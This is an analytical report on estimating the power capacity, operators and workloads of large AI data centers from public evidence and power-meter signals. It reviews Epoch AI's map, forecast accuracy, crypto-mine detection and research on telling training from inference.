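Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power for each of the eight buildings on the Abilene campus. They range from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. Its methodology describes the six only by type. Some are direct reports of power capacity, and others come from its cooling model or a model based on the number of chips.

The chip model uses this formula:

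IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The last factor covers networking, storage and other IT equipment. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), Crusoe disclosed that each building would have 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. SpaceX's stock-market filing gives about 210 MW for 110,000 similar chips at Colossus 2, or 1.91 kW each. At that rate, a building in Abilene would have about 109 MW of IT power.

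Other published figures give comparable results. The table shows four estimates an outsider could make, which are not necessarily among Epoch AI's six. Two of the four assume a peak PUE of 1.4.

| Evidence | Calculation | Facility power per building |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe's total for the campus | 1,200 MW ÷ 8 | 150 MW |
| The campus's two substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) ÷ 8 | 150 MW |
| Crusoe's figure for IT power | 103 MW × 1.4 | 144 MW |
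| Number of chips | 109 MW × 1.4 | 152 MW |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because Crusoe supplied three of the starting figures. Engineers also normally size substations for the developer's planned load, so the first two rows may reflect the same decision. Counting the chillers in a satellite image would rely less on Crusoe but would be less precise.

Epoch AI calls 147 MW the "most trustworthy and consistent" of the values. It must have given the higher estimates little weight, because the lowest of the six numbers is 139 MW and another is 190 MW, so a simple average would be at least 147.5 MW. This weighting seems reasonable, since Epoch AI considers chip counts more reliable than cooling equipment, and the published figures also point to about 150 MW.

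In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, said that six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 MW, had been delivered. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that this is exactly six times Crusoe's figure of 103 MW per building. Oracle's statement is good evidence that construction had progressed, but weaker evidence that the 103 MW figure is right, because both companies may be quoting the same design document. In late October, Epoch AI cut its estimate for the finished campus from 843 to 824 MW of IT power, according to its *AI data centers updates*. At a peak PUE of 1.4, this lowers the estimated facility power of each building from about 147 to 144 MW.

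Colossus 2 is a better test because the evidence comes from more than one source. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the visible cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power equipment about 900 MW. SpaceX's filing implied 946 MW, only 11% more than the cooling estimate.

### From private models to a public map

Much of the early tracking was commercial. SemiAnalysis published an analysis of the competition for AI data center space in March 2024. That September, *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) reported that the largest training clusters had reached 100,000 GPUs and that companies were planning clusters of more than 300,000 for 2025. SemiAnalysis' *AI Datacenter Model* describes the database behind this kind of work, which at one point covered over 4,000 data centers. The company builds it from property records, public-records requests, power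 data and satellite images. It sells access to investors and technology companies, so outsiders can't check most of its estimates.

Epoch AI's earlier free database of GPU clusters relied mainly on news reports and company statements. On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI launched a public map based on images and permits, with 13 sites, all in the United States. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) put their combined capacity at about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or around 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By September 16, 2026, the map covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of world capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A more recent Epoch AI count lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. It raises the figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, ahead of New Carlisle, the largest site in Epoch AI's November ranking.

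Estimated coverage was 46% on December 3, 2026. Coverage has grown much more slowly than the number of sites, partly because Epoch AI started with some of the largest ones and partly because the world's total keeps growing.

That total, the denominator of the percentage, comes from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales. At the map's launch, Epoch AI used a total of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents, but it later estimated that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025. With the higher figure, the original 13 sites would have made up 12.5% of the total. (Some of the difference is chips sold in the last weeks of the year.)

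The 90% confidence range for the current figure of 46% is wide, from 30% to 79%, because both the capacity of the mapped sites and the world total are uncertain. If the mapped sites had 30% more capacity than Epoch AI estimates and the world total were 25% lower, coverage would be about 80% (46 × 1.3 ÷ 0.75). Errors at individual sites partly cancel when Epoch AI adds up 99 of them, but shared assumptions, such as the delay between a chip's sale and its first use, can bias all the estimates in the same direction.

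### Where the leads come from

Epoch AI's searches usually start from published leads. The New York Times alerted it to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, and the data company Aterio had reported on Crusoe's Goodnight project in Texas. If satellite images don't reveal the exact location, Epoch AI's researchers use AI tools to search for a permit or another document with an address. Even the sites they found by chance, or by recognizing a company's standard building, were in places they already had a reason to search.

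A site with no publicity is therefore much less likely to be on the map. Other gaps are deliberate, because the map generally includes sites that opened in 2024 or later and will have at least 100 MW of IT power when complete, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. Many smaller or older data centers could together hold a lot of computing capacity.

The map also covers the United States better than other countries, because news coverage and online permits are easier to find there. Texas, Ohio and Virginia account for 29 of the 99 sites. Epoch AI uses a lower size threshold abroad to compensate, but Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the data, notes that only three of the 86 sites in an earlier version were Chinese. It attributes this to the limits of open sources, not to a lack of construction in China.

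This bias probably affects accuracy as well as coverage. Epoch AI can check its power estimates only at sites where another figure is available for comparison, and those sites tend to be well documented. Errors at obscure sites could be larger than the checks suggest.

### Forecasts for the first gigawatt sites

When Epoch AI launched the map, it forecast that five sites would probably reach 1 GW of facility power in 2026. The outcomes below are its later estimates of IT power multiplied by its usual peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4, depending on the operator.

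| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle | January | March |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | February | Between early April and mid-June |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville | March, "borderline" | About 760 MW in the latest count |
| Meta, Prometheus | May | About 810 MW in the latest count |
| OpenAI, Abilene | July | Around November 1 |

None of the five sites reached 1 GW on time. Three were about two to four months late, and Fayetteville and Prometheus would still be below 1 GW even with a peak PUE of 1.4. If the errors had been random, some sites should have been early. Because the errors were all in the same direction, averaging the five forecasts couldn't have removed them.

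One likely cause is that the last stage of construction happens indoors. By default, Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing. Workers may take much longer than that to install and test the servers, and satellite images won't show the delay. Companies also define "operational" differently. Some count from when a site first draws power, and others count from when its computing clusters come online.

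A building can look finished from the outside before it is operating, as happened at Abilene. An image from March 24, 2026 showed the third and fourth buildings apparently complete, though with fewer parked cars than the first two. In its April 17 report on Stargate, Epoch AI estimated that four buildings were operating, with 0.6 GW of facility power. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matched the IT power of only two buildings. Epoch AI then cut its estimate to about 0.3 GW and delayed the rest of the schedule, according to its *Changelog*.

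An industry expert familiar with the Prometheus project told Epoch AI that five ordinary data centers and a tent building there were not used for AI in the way it had assumed. After correcting this error, Epoch AI lowered its projected capacity for the finished site from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Slow construction may therefore not explain all of the missed forecast.

Forecasts of size seem to have been more accurate than forecasts of dates. Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. Its latest estimate is 1.475 million, about 5% higher, and no other site on the map has more.

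The forecasts were also much more accurate than Elon Musk's. According to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*, Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2 was already a gigawatt-scale cluster and would reach 1.5 GW by April. In early April, Epoch AI estimated that it had 490 MW of IT power, or roughly 690 MW of facility power.

This test is weaker than it appears because most of the outcomes in the table are themselves Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the site's later buildings partly by how long the earlier ones took, and the November date for Abilene is a similar extrapolation. *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, from Cleanview, which also tracks data centers, provides some outside evidence. Cleanview analyzed satellite images itself and agrees that New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March. But it reports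 that Abilene's third and fourth buildings still weren't online in June, while Epoch AI counts them as operational from May 23.

### Why trackers disagree

Trackers agree fairly well when they count the same objects. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* reports 119 chillers at the site on August 22, 2025, and Epoch AI counted 121 in an image from September 8. Both estimated that the chillers could support about 200 MW.

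Their rankings differ more, mainly because they define a site differently. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026) compared the two at the start of the year. SemiAnalysis put Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus at the top and New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first to reach 1 GW. SemiAnalysis had combined separate campuses whose high-speed links let them train a model together. Epoch AI normally groups buildings only if they are less than about 10 kilometers apart.

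Sources may sometimes disagree because one doesn't say which kind of power it reports. Microsoft is taking over land next to OpenAI's campus in Abilene, and Epoch AI gives the new site 900 MW of facility power. Lockwood's *AI datacenters*, a list that excludes rumors, gives 700 MW. Both figures would be right if the lower one is IT power and the site has a peak PUE of about 1.3, but Lockwood's entry doesn't specify whether it refers to IT or facility power.

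### Why the user often stays unknown

Because rental contracts are often confidential, a site's user can stay unknown even when its power is well estimated. In a version of the database with 96 sites, Epoch AI named the owner of the chips at 86 (90%) but a user at only 71 (74%). It labels each name "confident", "likely" or "speculative", so the share of sites with a firmly identified user is probably lower.

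In a typical case, Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* estimates the IT power of Amazon's site in Madison County at 284 MW but lists its user as "Anthropic (speculative)". Knowing the type of chip would narrow down the possible users only slightly, because companies rent out chips they designed for themselves. For example, Epoch AI lists a site called Anthropic Lake Mariner that is full of Google's TPUs.

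Epoch AI often infers a site's chips from its owner, so a mistake about the owner can also affect its estimate of the site's computing capacity. On October 30, 2026, it listed Meta as the speculative owner and user of a data center in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. In the same revision, it changed the expected mix of chips and cut the site's projected capacity from 3.7 million to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

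Several companies may share a site, and their shares can change without any new construction. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes estimates of the total computing capacity each of the largest AI developers uses, but these aren't broken down by site. Epoch AI names three users of Colossus 2 but doesn't say how much of the site each one has. An outsider who knows that the site has 1,246 MW of IT power still can't tell how much of it any one company could use for a training run.

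## Load patterns and network traffic as clues to the kind of work

Daily patterns of electricity use differ between some kinds of computing, so hourly meter readings give a utility some evidence of a site's workload. The public can occasionally get similar data from the power plant that supplies a site. The evidence is indirect because a meter records a site's total use, not which machines account for it. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) explains that utilities never needed to know more, since the demands of millions of small customers average out to a predictable total.

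### Five kinds of site

The table compares five kinds of site that could each draw 100 MW. *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes most of the electrical differences. The entries are typical, and all of them have exceptions.

| Kind of site | Load over a day | When power prices spike | Backup power | Cooling and buildings | Outside network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Steady for weeks, with short drops | Usually keeps running | Generators, often for only part of the load | Dense racks in large halls, often liquid-cooled | Very light at a single site, very heavy if a run spans several |
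| User-facing inference | Higher by day than at night | Keeps running | Generators and batteries | Much the same as training | Moderate |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Flat | Shuts down | Usually none | Warehouses or containers with simple cooling | Very light |
| Ordinary cloud computing | Daily cycle for computing, flat for storage | Keeps running | Generators and batteries | Less dense racks, mostly air-cooled | Heavy |
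| Smelter or similar plant | Flat | May cut back under contract | Varies | Furnaces, stacks and raw materials | Very light |

A flat load is poor evidence of AI training, because mines, storage sites and smelters also have one. Koopmanschap and Barten add telephone exchanges, paper mills, chip factories and buildings with a lot of refrigeration. A large load isn't conclusive either, since Bashir and colleagues note that the largest industrial plants approach 2.4 GW. But an analyst can usually rule out a smelter from a satellite image.

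Grid operators' methods of sorting large customers aren't designed to identify workloads. *Characterizing Large Loads* (Fitzmaurice, Tacke and colleagues, 2025) proposes classifying loads by their size, how quickly they vary, and how far the customer can adjust them to help the grid. Two sites in the same category could be doing entirely different work.

### Training and inference over a day

Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* that training resembles a large, steady industrial load when measured hour by hour, because thousands of chips work near full power for days or months. The load from inference, by contrast, rises and falls with users' habits over the day and the week.

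Training loads can drop suddenly because one failed machine can halt the whole run. According to Meier and colleagues, such a failure can cut the active load by as much as half, and a run may stop and restart tens of times a day. Hourly readings mostly hide these drops. If the load falls by 40% for six minutes, the average for that hour falls by only 4%.

The amount of power a server draws is a weak clue to its workload. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, tested servers with four H100s each, rated at 3.52 kW. A server answering live requests drew about 2.8 kW once requests reached 25 a second, and one processing a large batch of prompts reached the same level. The combined draw of sixteen servers training an image model swung between 12 and 48 kW, or 0.75 to 3 kW per server.

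Vercellino and colleagues then simulated a year at two data centers. One ran training and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a particular task), with job timing based on records from a Shanghai AI laboratory. The other served users, with timing based on requests to Microsoft's cloud. As expected, load at the site serving users rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. But the training site had a daily cycle too, because researchers submitted more jobs after 8 a.m. At both sites, the cycle faded as the servers became busier.

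The simulations also give the ratio of each site's highest load in the year to its average load:

| Average share of servers in use | Training and fine-tuning site | Inference site |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 2.06 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.21 |

The two sites are almost identical by this measure from 40% upward. The result applies best to a cluster that many researchers share, because the simulated training site ran between about 2,500 and 10,000 jobs a day. A frontier training run is a single job that may occupy every chip for months, so a daily cycle would be surprising. A strong daily cycle is therefore good evidence against one large run, but not against training in general.

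### Where a flat load misleads

The absence of a daily cycle is weaker evidence, because inference can also run around the clock. In batch inference, a model processes a large set of prompts with no user waiting for each answer. Energy Central's *Understanding AI Data Center Load Characteristic*, an industry forum post, describes batch inference as part of the steady load on the grid. Operators can also schedule it for hours when user demand is low. Suppose users need 90 MW at 3 p.m. but only 40 MW at 3 a.m. If the operator runs 50 MW of batch work at 3 a.m., the meter shows 90 MW at both times.

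Using the spare capacity for training would give the same readings. If users need 65 MW on average, training uses the other 25 MW, most of it at night. An observer who attributed the whole 90 MW to training would overestimate it by a factor of 3.6. A site that serves users in several time zones might have a fairly flat load even without any extra work.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference. In this kind of training, the model generates many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Generating the answers can take most of the computing, and the chips perform the same operations as in inference. Because no users are waiting, the load can stay steady day and night, but a batch job that generates millions of answers for a customer could produce the same hourly readings.

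### Why mines respond to prices

Cryptocurrency mines are easier to recognize, because they lose money when electricity is expensive. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) reports that the bitcoin network awards 3.125 bitcoins about every ten minutes, and that a bitcoin was worth about $71,000 in early March 2026. That came to about 450 bitcoins, or $32 million, a day, which miners share roughly in proportion to their computing power.

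If the whole Bitcoin network makes 1,000 quintillion calculations a second, a mining machine that makes 255 trillion earns about $8.15 a day. It draws 5.3 kW, or 127 kilowatt-hours a day, which works out to about $64 per megawatt-hour. The network's actual speed that month varied between 840 and 1,600 quintillion, which gives a range of $40 to $76. Leaving aside transaction fees and cooling, the owner loses money by running the machine when power costs more than it earns. An H100 that rents for $2 an hour and uses 1.8 kW, including cooling, brings in about $1,100 per megawatt-hour, so its owner has little reason to switch it off except when power prices are extreme.

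Texas miners have further reasons to cut their power use. The Congressional Research Service reports that they can avoid fees based on their use at peak times, resell power they have already bought, and in some cases collect payments for offering to cut back. Meier and colleagues report that mines can shed 80–95% of their load and return to full power within about 20 minutes. An observer with a site's hourly load data could compare it with the market price. A 300 MW site that repeatedly falls to between 15 and 60 MW when prices spike is probably a mine.

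This test may become less reliable as AI sites become more flexible. In Phoenix, Arizona, Nvidia, Emerald AI and a local utility showed that an AI cluster could reduce its power on request by pausing jobs and slowing its chips. The trial cut the power of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours, which still looks very different from a mine shutting down. The test can also miss mines that burn waste gas at oil and gas wells, because they have no market price to respond to.

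### How the EIA found 137 mines

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) compiled its list of 137 cryptocurrency mines from trade publications, company financial reports, news articles, internet searches and mining companies' answers to letters from members of Congress, according to its report *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024). It didn't find the mines by looking for unusual loads. The agency found the maximum power of 101 mines, totaling 10,275 MW, but had both location and capacity for only 52.

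Electricity records did help at a few sites. At five small power plants in Montana, New York and Pennsylvania, generation rose sharply from 2021, when cryptocurrency miners set up there, and a growing share of the electricity was used on site. But the EIA had already identified the plants as mining sites from press articles and company reports. Without those, the records would have shown only that a new customer was using a lot of power.

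In early 2024 the EIA began a mandatory monthly survey of miners, but withdrew it on March 1 after mining companies challenged it in court. The agency had not tried again by April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

EIA (2026) identified 196 companies for its voluntary pilot surveys of data centers and planned to ask each about the energy use of at least one site. According to Senator Warren's office (2026), the EIA told two senators that it expected to finish the pilots by September 30 and would then develop a mandatory survey.

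### Mines converted to AI

The EIA's list of mines dates from January 2024, and some mines have changed use since then. Two of the largest were in Rockdale, Texas, on the site of a former aluminum smelter, and their operators told the state that each could need up to 500 MW. In January 2026 Riot Platforms, which owns one of them, announced that it would lease 25 MW of data center capacity there to the chip designer AMD. At Lake Mariner, in New York, TeraWulf began mining bitcoin in 2022 beside a retired coal plant, and Anthropic now has a data center there.

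Cryptocurrency mining companies can offer AI developers a working grid connection, which might otherwise take years to get. The developer may not need to file a new request, so the utility's records may still list the site as a mine. If owners converted a tenth of the mining capacity that the EIA counted, AI companies would gain about 1 GW, roughly the size of the largest single AI sites. An observer who ruled out known mines would miss that capacity.

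A Bitcoin mine that switches to AI can keep its power connection, but the owner has to replace the chips, which are designed only for mining, and often much of the building. Meier and colleagues find that most mines have no backup generators or batteries, and some report a PUE of only about 1.04, which means they use little power for cooling. New generators and chillers at a mine are therefore a good reason to check whether it is being converted. The load would probably fall during the work, then return but no longer respond to prices as it did before.

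A partly converted site would show both patterns. If a 300 MW site falls only to about 160 MW when prices spike, perhaps half of it is still mining. Old images don't help here. SatVu's thermal image of Rockdale, for example, was probably taken long before the AMD lease.

### How much data each workload sends

Network traffic could help where load patterns are ambiguous. Training at a single site needs very little traffic in or out, because the chips exchange their results inside the building. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At about 4 bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text, which an ordinary 10 Gbit/s link could deliver in 13 hours.

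A training run split between two sites needs far more. At each step the sites have to pool their gradients, the numbers that indicate how each parameter should change. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each, the gradients come to 2 TB. If the sites exchange them every 10 seconds, each has to send:

2 TB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 Tbit/s

A site that writes 10 million tokens a second for users sends:

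10 million tokens × 4 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 0.32 Gbit/s

The training link carries 5,000 times as much data as the text inference traffic. The real gap would be smaller, because addresses and formatting add data to each piece of text. Even if they made the inference traffic 50 times larger, it would reach only 16 Gbit/s, a hundredth of the training traffic. Video would narrow the gap much further, since 100,000 streams at 5 Mbit/s total 500 Gbit/s.

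The clue weakens if the sites synchronize less often. With an exchange every 500 steps instead of every step, the average falls from 1.6 Tbit/s to 3.2 Gbit/s. Compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 reduces it to 0.8 Gbit/s, which is easy to mistake for inference. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that a method of this kind, called DiLoCo, could match ordinary training with 500 times less communication. Their models had at most 400 million parameters, so the result doesn't establish how well the method would work for a frontier model. (It could also help a developer hide a run by spreading it over many sites.)

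Reinforcement learning can also reduce the traffic, because one site can write the answers while another updates the model. Sending 2 TB of new parameters every 10 minutes takes 27 Gbit/s, and the answers are only text.

Heavy traffic isn't proof of training either. Cloud companies constantly copy customers' files between data centers, and a large backup could fill the same link. A steady 1.6 Tbit/s between two buildings full of AI chips would be much stronger evidence of training than the same traffic between two ordinary cloud sites.

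### What network observers can see

Few outsiders can measure this traffic, but some can find the cables. Companies generally need permission to lay fiber along public roads or across railways, and the permits can reveal a new route. A direct route between two AI campuses suggests the owner wants to use them together. But a single pair of optical fibers can carry 20 Tbit/s or more, so a developer could send 1.6 Tbit/s through a pair leased in an existing cable without laying new fiber.

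Internet address records are also public. Regional registries list the organization that holds each block of addresses, and routing data show which networks connect to each other. These records might reveal that an AI company is renting space in someone else's data center. However, they often give the company's headquarters instead of the building where the computers are, and they may not include a private link between two sites.

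Traffic volume is usually visible only to the companies that carry the data, or to an intelligence agency that taps the cable. Encryption hides the content but usually not the amount, timing or destination. Regular bursts at each training step would be stronger evidence of training than a high average volume. But some equipment encrypts the entire optical signal and transmits at a constant rate even when there is nothing to send. Someone tapping such a link could learn its capacity but not how much of it was in use.

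Microsoft's network for training across sites is the best documented, mainly because the company announced it. In November 2025, Microsoft said that a dedicated network linked its Fairwater site near Atlanta, Georgia, to the one in Wisconsin, more than 1,000 kilometers away, so the two could train a model together. It also said it had added more than 120,000 "fiber miles" across the United States in a year. Fiber miles normally count every strand in a cable, so the cable routes could be far shorter than that. A single 700-mile cable with 144 strands would account for about 100,000 fiber miles. The announcement is good evidence that the two sites can share a training run, but outsiders can't tell when they do.

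Electricity data might help show whether the sites in Georgia and Wisconsin are sharing a training run. Meier and colleagues explain that when one data center in a shared run trips offline, it signals the others to pause, so their power falls too. If the two sites repeatedly lost load at the same moment, a shared run would be a likely explanation. Grid faults can also cause many data centers to drop out together, as in Northern Virginia in July 2024, when about 1,500 MW of load disappeared. But an ordinary local fault is unlikely to affect two sites that far apart. Hourly readings are too coarse to show whether two drops happened in the same second or half an hour apart.

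## Second-by-second power as a sign of training

A meter that reads a site's power several times a second can detect the steady rhythm of a training run's iterations, which hourly readings can't show. Inference usually lacks this rhythm, so in simulations a fairly ordinary power meter is enough to distinguish training from inference.

### Why thousands of chips swing together

Chips use more power when computing than when exchanging results. All the chips in a training run wait for the slowest one at every step, so the whole cluster moves between high and low power together. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that the chips' power swings therefore add up instead of averaging out.

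Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, modeled these power swings to study their effect on the grid. They put the rate at 0.5 to 1.5 training steps per second, or 0.5–1.5 hertz (Hz). In their model, power stays high for 55–80% of each step, then falls by about 30%. Suppose a training job peaks at 100 MW, takes one step a second, and spends 65% of each step at high power. It draws 100 MW for 0.65 seconds and 70 MW for 0.35 seconds, an average of 89.5 MW.

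Real swings may be deeper. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a power supply to smooth them, reports that an H100's power can drop by 80% when the chip pauses to communicate. By its figures, a job on 50,000 GPUs might swing between 35 MW and 7 MW. Developers try to overlap communication with computing, which makes the drops in power smaller, so the swing probably varies a lot between runs.

A server that answers users also works in steps, but requests constantly join and leave, so the amount of work per step keeps changing. Each group of servers runs on its own schedule. Independent power swings partly cancel, so the total power of 10,000 independent servers swings only about 100 times as much as that of one server, compared with 10,000 times as much if they were synchronized.

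### A simulated data center

To test their method, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a site's power with Ko and Zhu's training model. They assumed that one large run accounts for 90% of the site's peak AI power, and that four smaller training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. In the comparison case, inference replaces the large run and the small jobs continue, so the detector must find a large run at a site where some training is always happening.

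Ko and Zhu hadn't modeled inference, so Kimpson and colleagues simulated it themselves. In their simulation, writing answers makes power vary irregularly at anything from 0.1 to 4 Hz, and the variation grows and shrinks over several seconds. Incoming prompts add brief pulses, one every 12.5 seconds on average. The researchers deliberately made this variation large. Within the range of frequencies they search, simulated inference varies more than training does, so a test that looked only for fluctuating power would flag the wrong site.

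A spectrum of the power draw, which shows how strongly power varies at each frequency, distinguishes training from inference. Training produces a narrow peak at the frequency at which its steps repeat, while the variation from inference spreads across the whole range.

### Following a rhythm that drifts

The peak is harder to find because training runs speed up and slow down, which changes its frequency. Kimpson and colleagues cite research on large clusters in which overheated chips and congested network links slowed training by tens of percent, for anything from tens of seconds to hours. If a run at one step a second slows by 20%, its peak moves from 1 Hz to 0.8 Hz. A single spectrum of the whole period would smear the peak across the frequencies in between.

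A Viterbi tracker follows the peak. Engineers developed this method for sonar, and physicists later used it to search for gravitational waves. The tracker cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and calculates a spectrum for each. It divides the range from 0.3 to 1.7 Hz into 23 bins, each 0.0625 Hz wide. For each bin it calculates a contrast, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bin's strength to the median strength in that frame. A contrast of 0 means the bin's strength equals the median, and a contrast of 1 means it is about 2.7 times the median.

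Finally, the tracker looks for the path through the frames, one bin per frame, with the highest score:

Path score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of bins moved) ÷ number of frames

Subtracting the moves discourages the tracker from jumping to whichever bin happens to be strongest in each frame. Here is an invented example with four frames and three bins:

| Frequency | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 |
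|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0000 Hz | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| 0.9375 Hz | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.8750 Hz | 3.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The best path stays at 0.875 Hz for two frames and then climbs one bin at a time. Its contrasts add up to 11.3 and it moves two bins, so it scores (11.3 − 2) ÷ 4, or about 2.3. A path that stayed at 0.875 Hz throughout would score 1.5.

With inference, high contrasts turn up in scattered bins, so a path has to either make many moves or pass through ordinary bins. In one simulated example of inference, the best path scored 0.73. For a full five minutes, a threshold of about 0.91 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, Kimpson and colleagues compared the tracker with a test that looks for one sharp peak at a fixed frequency:

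| Typical drift in the cadence | Runs the tracker detected | Runs the fixed-frequency test detected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% |
| 0.1 Hz | 100% | 59% |
| 0.4 Hz | 100% | 23% |

The tracker still detected 96% of runs at a drift of 1.5 Hz, probably far more drift than a normal run would have. The fixed-frequency test is nearly as good as the tracker when the cadence is steady, but it misses four runs in ten at a drift of 0.1 Hz, which is well within the slowdowns researchers have seen on real clusters.

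These rates come from 200 simulated windows with the large run and 200 without it. A false-alarm rate of 1% is only two windows out of 200, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 3.5%. At 3.5%, a site with no large training job would set off about ten alarms a day instead of three, before any evidence is pooled.

### How fast the meter has to be

As well as taking at least two readings a second, the meter must average the power for each reading over no more than half a second. In the 100 MW example, one cycle lasts exactly one second, so any one-second average covers 0.65 seconds at 100 MW and 0.35 seconds at 70 MW, wherever in the cycle it starts. Every such reading would be 89.5 MW, however often the meter took one, and the cycle would not show. Half-second averages would still vary between 79 and 100 MW.

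Averaging power over one second leaves some training rhythms visible. If each step takes two seconds, a little over 60% of the main power swing survives. In the simulations, averaging over one second cut detection to 32%, and taking only one reading a second cut it to 33%.

The minimum of two readings a second applies only to meters that don't filter out fast variation. At that rate, a meter can't properly record a cadence above 1 Hz, and a run at 1.3 Hz produces a misleading peak at 0.7 Hz. The tracker can follow that peak just as well, but many meters filter out fast variation to avoid such errors. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second, so an inspector would be safer asking for at least four.

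Hourly utility data can't show the one-second power cycle. An hour holds 3,600 cycles of the example job, and where the hour begins and ends within a cycle changes the average by at most about 2 kW out of 89,500 kW. Satellites pass too rarely to record the cycle. Even continuous thermal video from orbit would probably not show it, because heat takes much longer than a second to travel from the chips through the cooling system to the outdoor equipment.

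### Chip, cable, site and grid

Measurements taken closer to the chip give a stronger, more informative signal about the workload, but they require more access and cooperation.

| Where | Readings per second | Best result so far | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip | 1 | 98.2% accuracy on nine models of GPU | An inspector has to trust the operator's software |
| Power cable of one chip | About 200,000 to 10 million | 97% accuracy on one H200 | Each chip needs its own probe |
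| The site's power supply | At least 2 | At least 96% detection, in simulation | Other loads can have a similar rhythm |
| Substation | 30 or 60 | Recorded a rhythmic load at a real data center | Several sites may share a substation |
| Distant grid sensors | 30 or 60 | Recorded large, sudden losses of load | A training run's effect is probably too small |

Nvidia's chips already report their own power, temperature, memory use and other quantities. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs of AI and other software. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else 98.2% of the time. One reading a second is enough here because the classifier doesn't need to detect the cadence. It can use readings that a facility meter doesn't record, such as a chip's memory use.

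The classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of the runs that weren't training. At a site with 100,000 chips and no training, the same rate would wrongly flag about 3,000 chips, far fewer than a frontier run needs. But if many chips were doing the same unusual job, the classifier might wrongly flag all of them. The counter readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so Rahman and Tajdari's method relies on tamper-resistant hardware to guarantee that they are real.

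Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a probe around the power cable of a single H200. They took 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, and their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy on models it wasn't trained on. The easiest part of training to recognize was the update to the model's parameters. The chip's memory speed limits this step, so the processor does less work and the current becomes quieter. A facility meter is far too slow to pick out that pattern, so detection with one depends on the overall rhythm instead.

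Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a different check on the same kind of chip. The operator declares what the chip will do, an inspector records that work, and a monitor flags anything that doesn't resemble the recordings, so the monitor needs no examples of training. On the test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes of training during declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

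That is an excellent result for one chip, but 100,000 probes with the same error rate would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector would have to monitor a sample of chips, or investigate only when many chips set off alarms together. The recordings must also cover everything the operator has declared. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. The experiment used a model with only 168 million parameters, so it doesn't establish how well the check would work on chips in a frontier run.

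A single meter on the power supply can cover a whole site, which makes it much more practical than a probe on every chip. Researchers need readings from a large cluster to test the idea properly, because a lone chip has no others to wait for. On the A100 that Kimpson and colleagues measured, the cadence changed power draw by only about 0.4%. But operators rarely release readings from large clusters. Vercellino and colleagues point out that one published profile of a whole site in training lasts only a few minutes and gives relative power, not megawatts.

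### What grid sensors have recorded

Many utilities already own sensors that are fast enough. Phasor measurement units, which record voltage and current on the grid, typically report 30 or 60 times a second. On a line that supplies only one data center, such a unit could replace the facility meter, but an outsider would have trouble getting the data.

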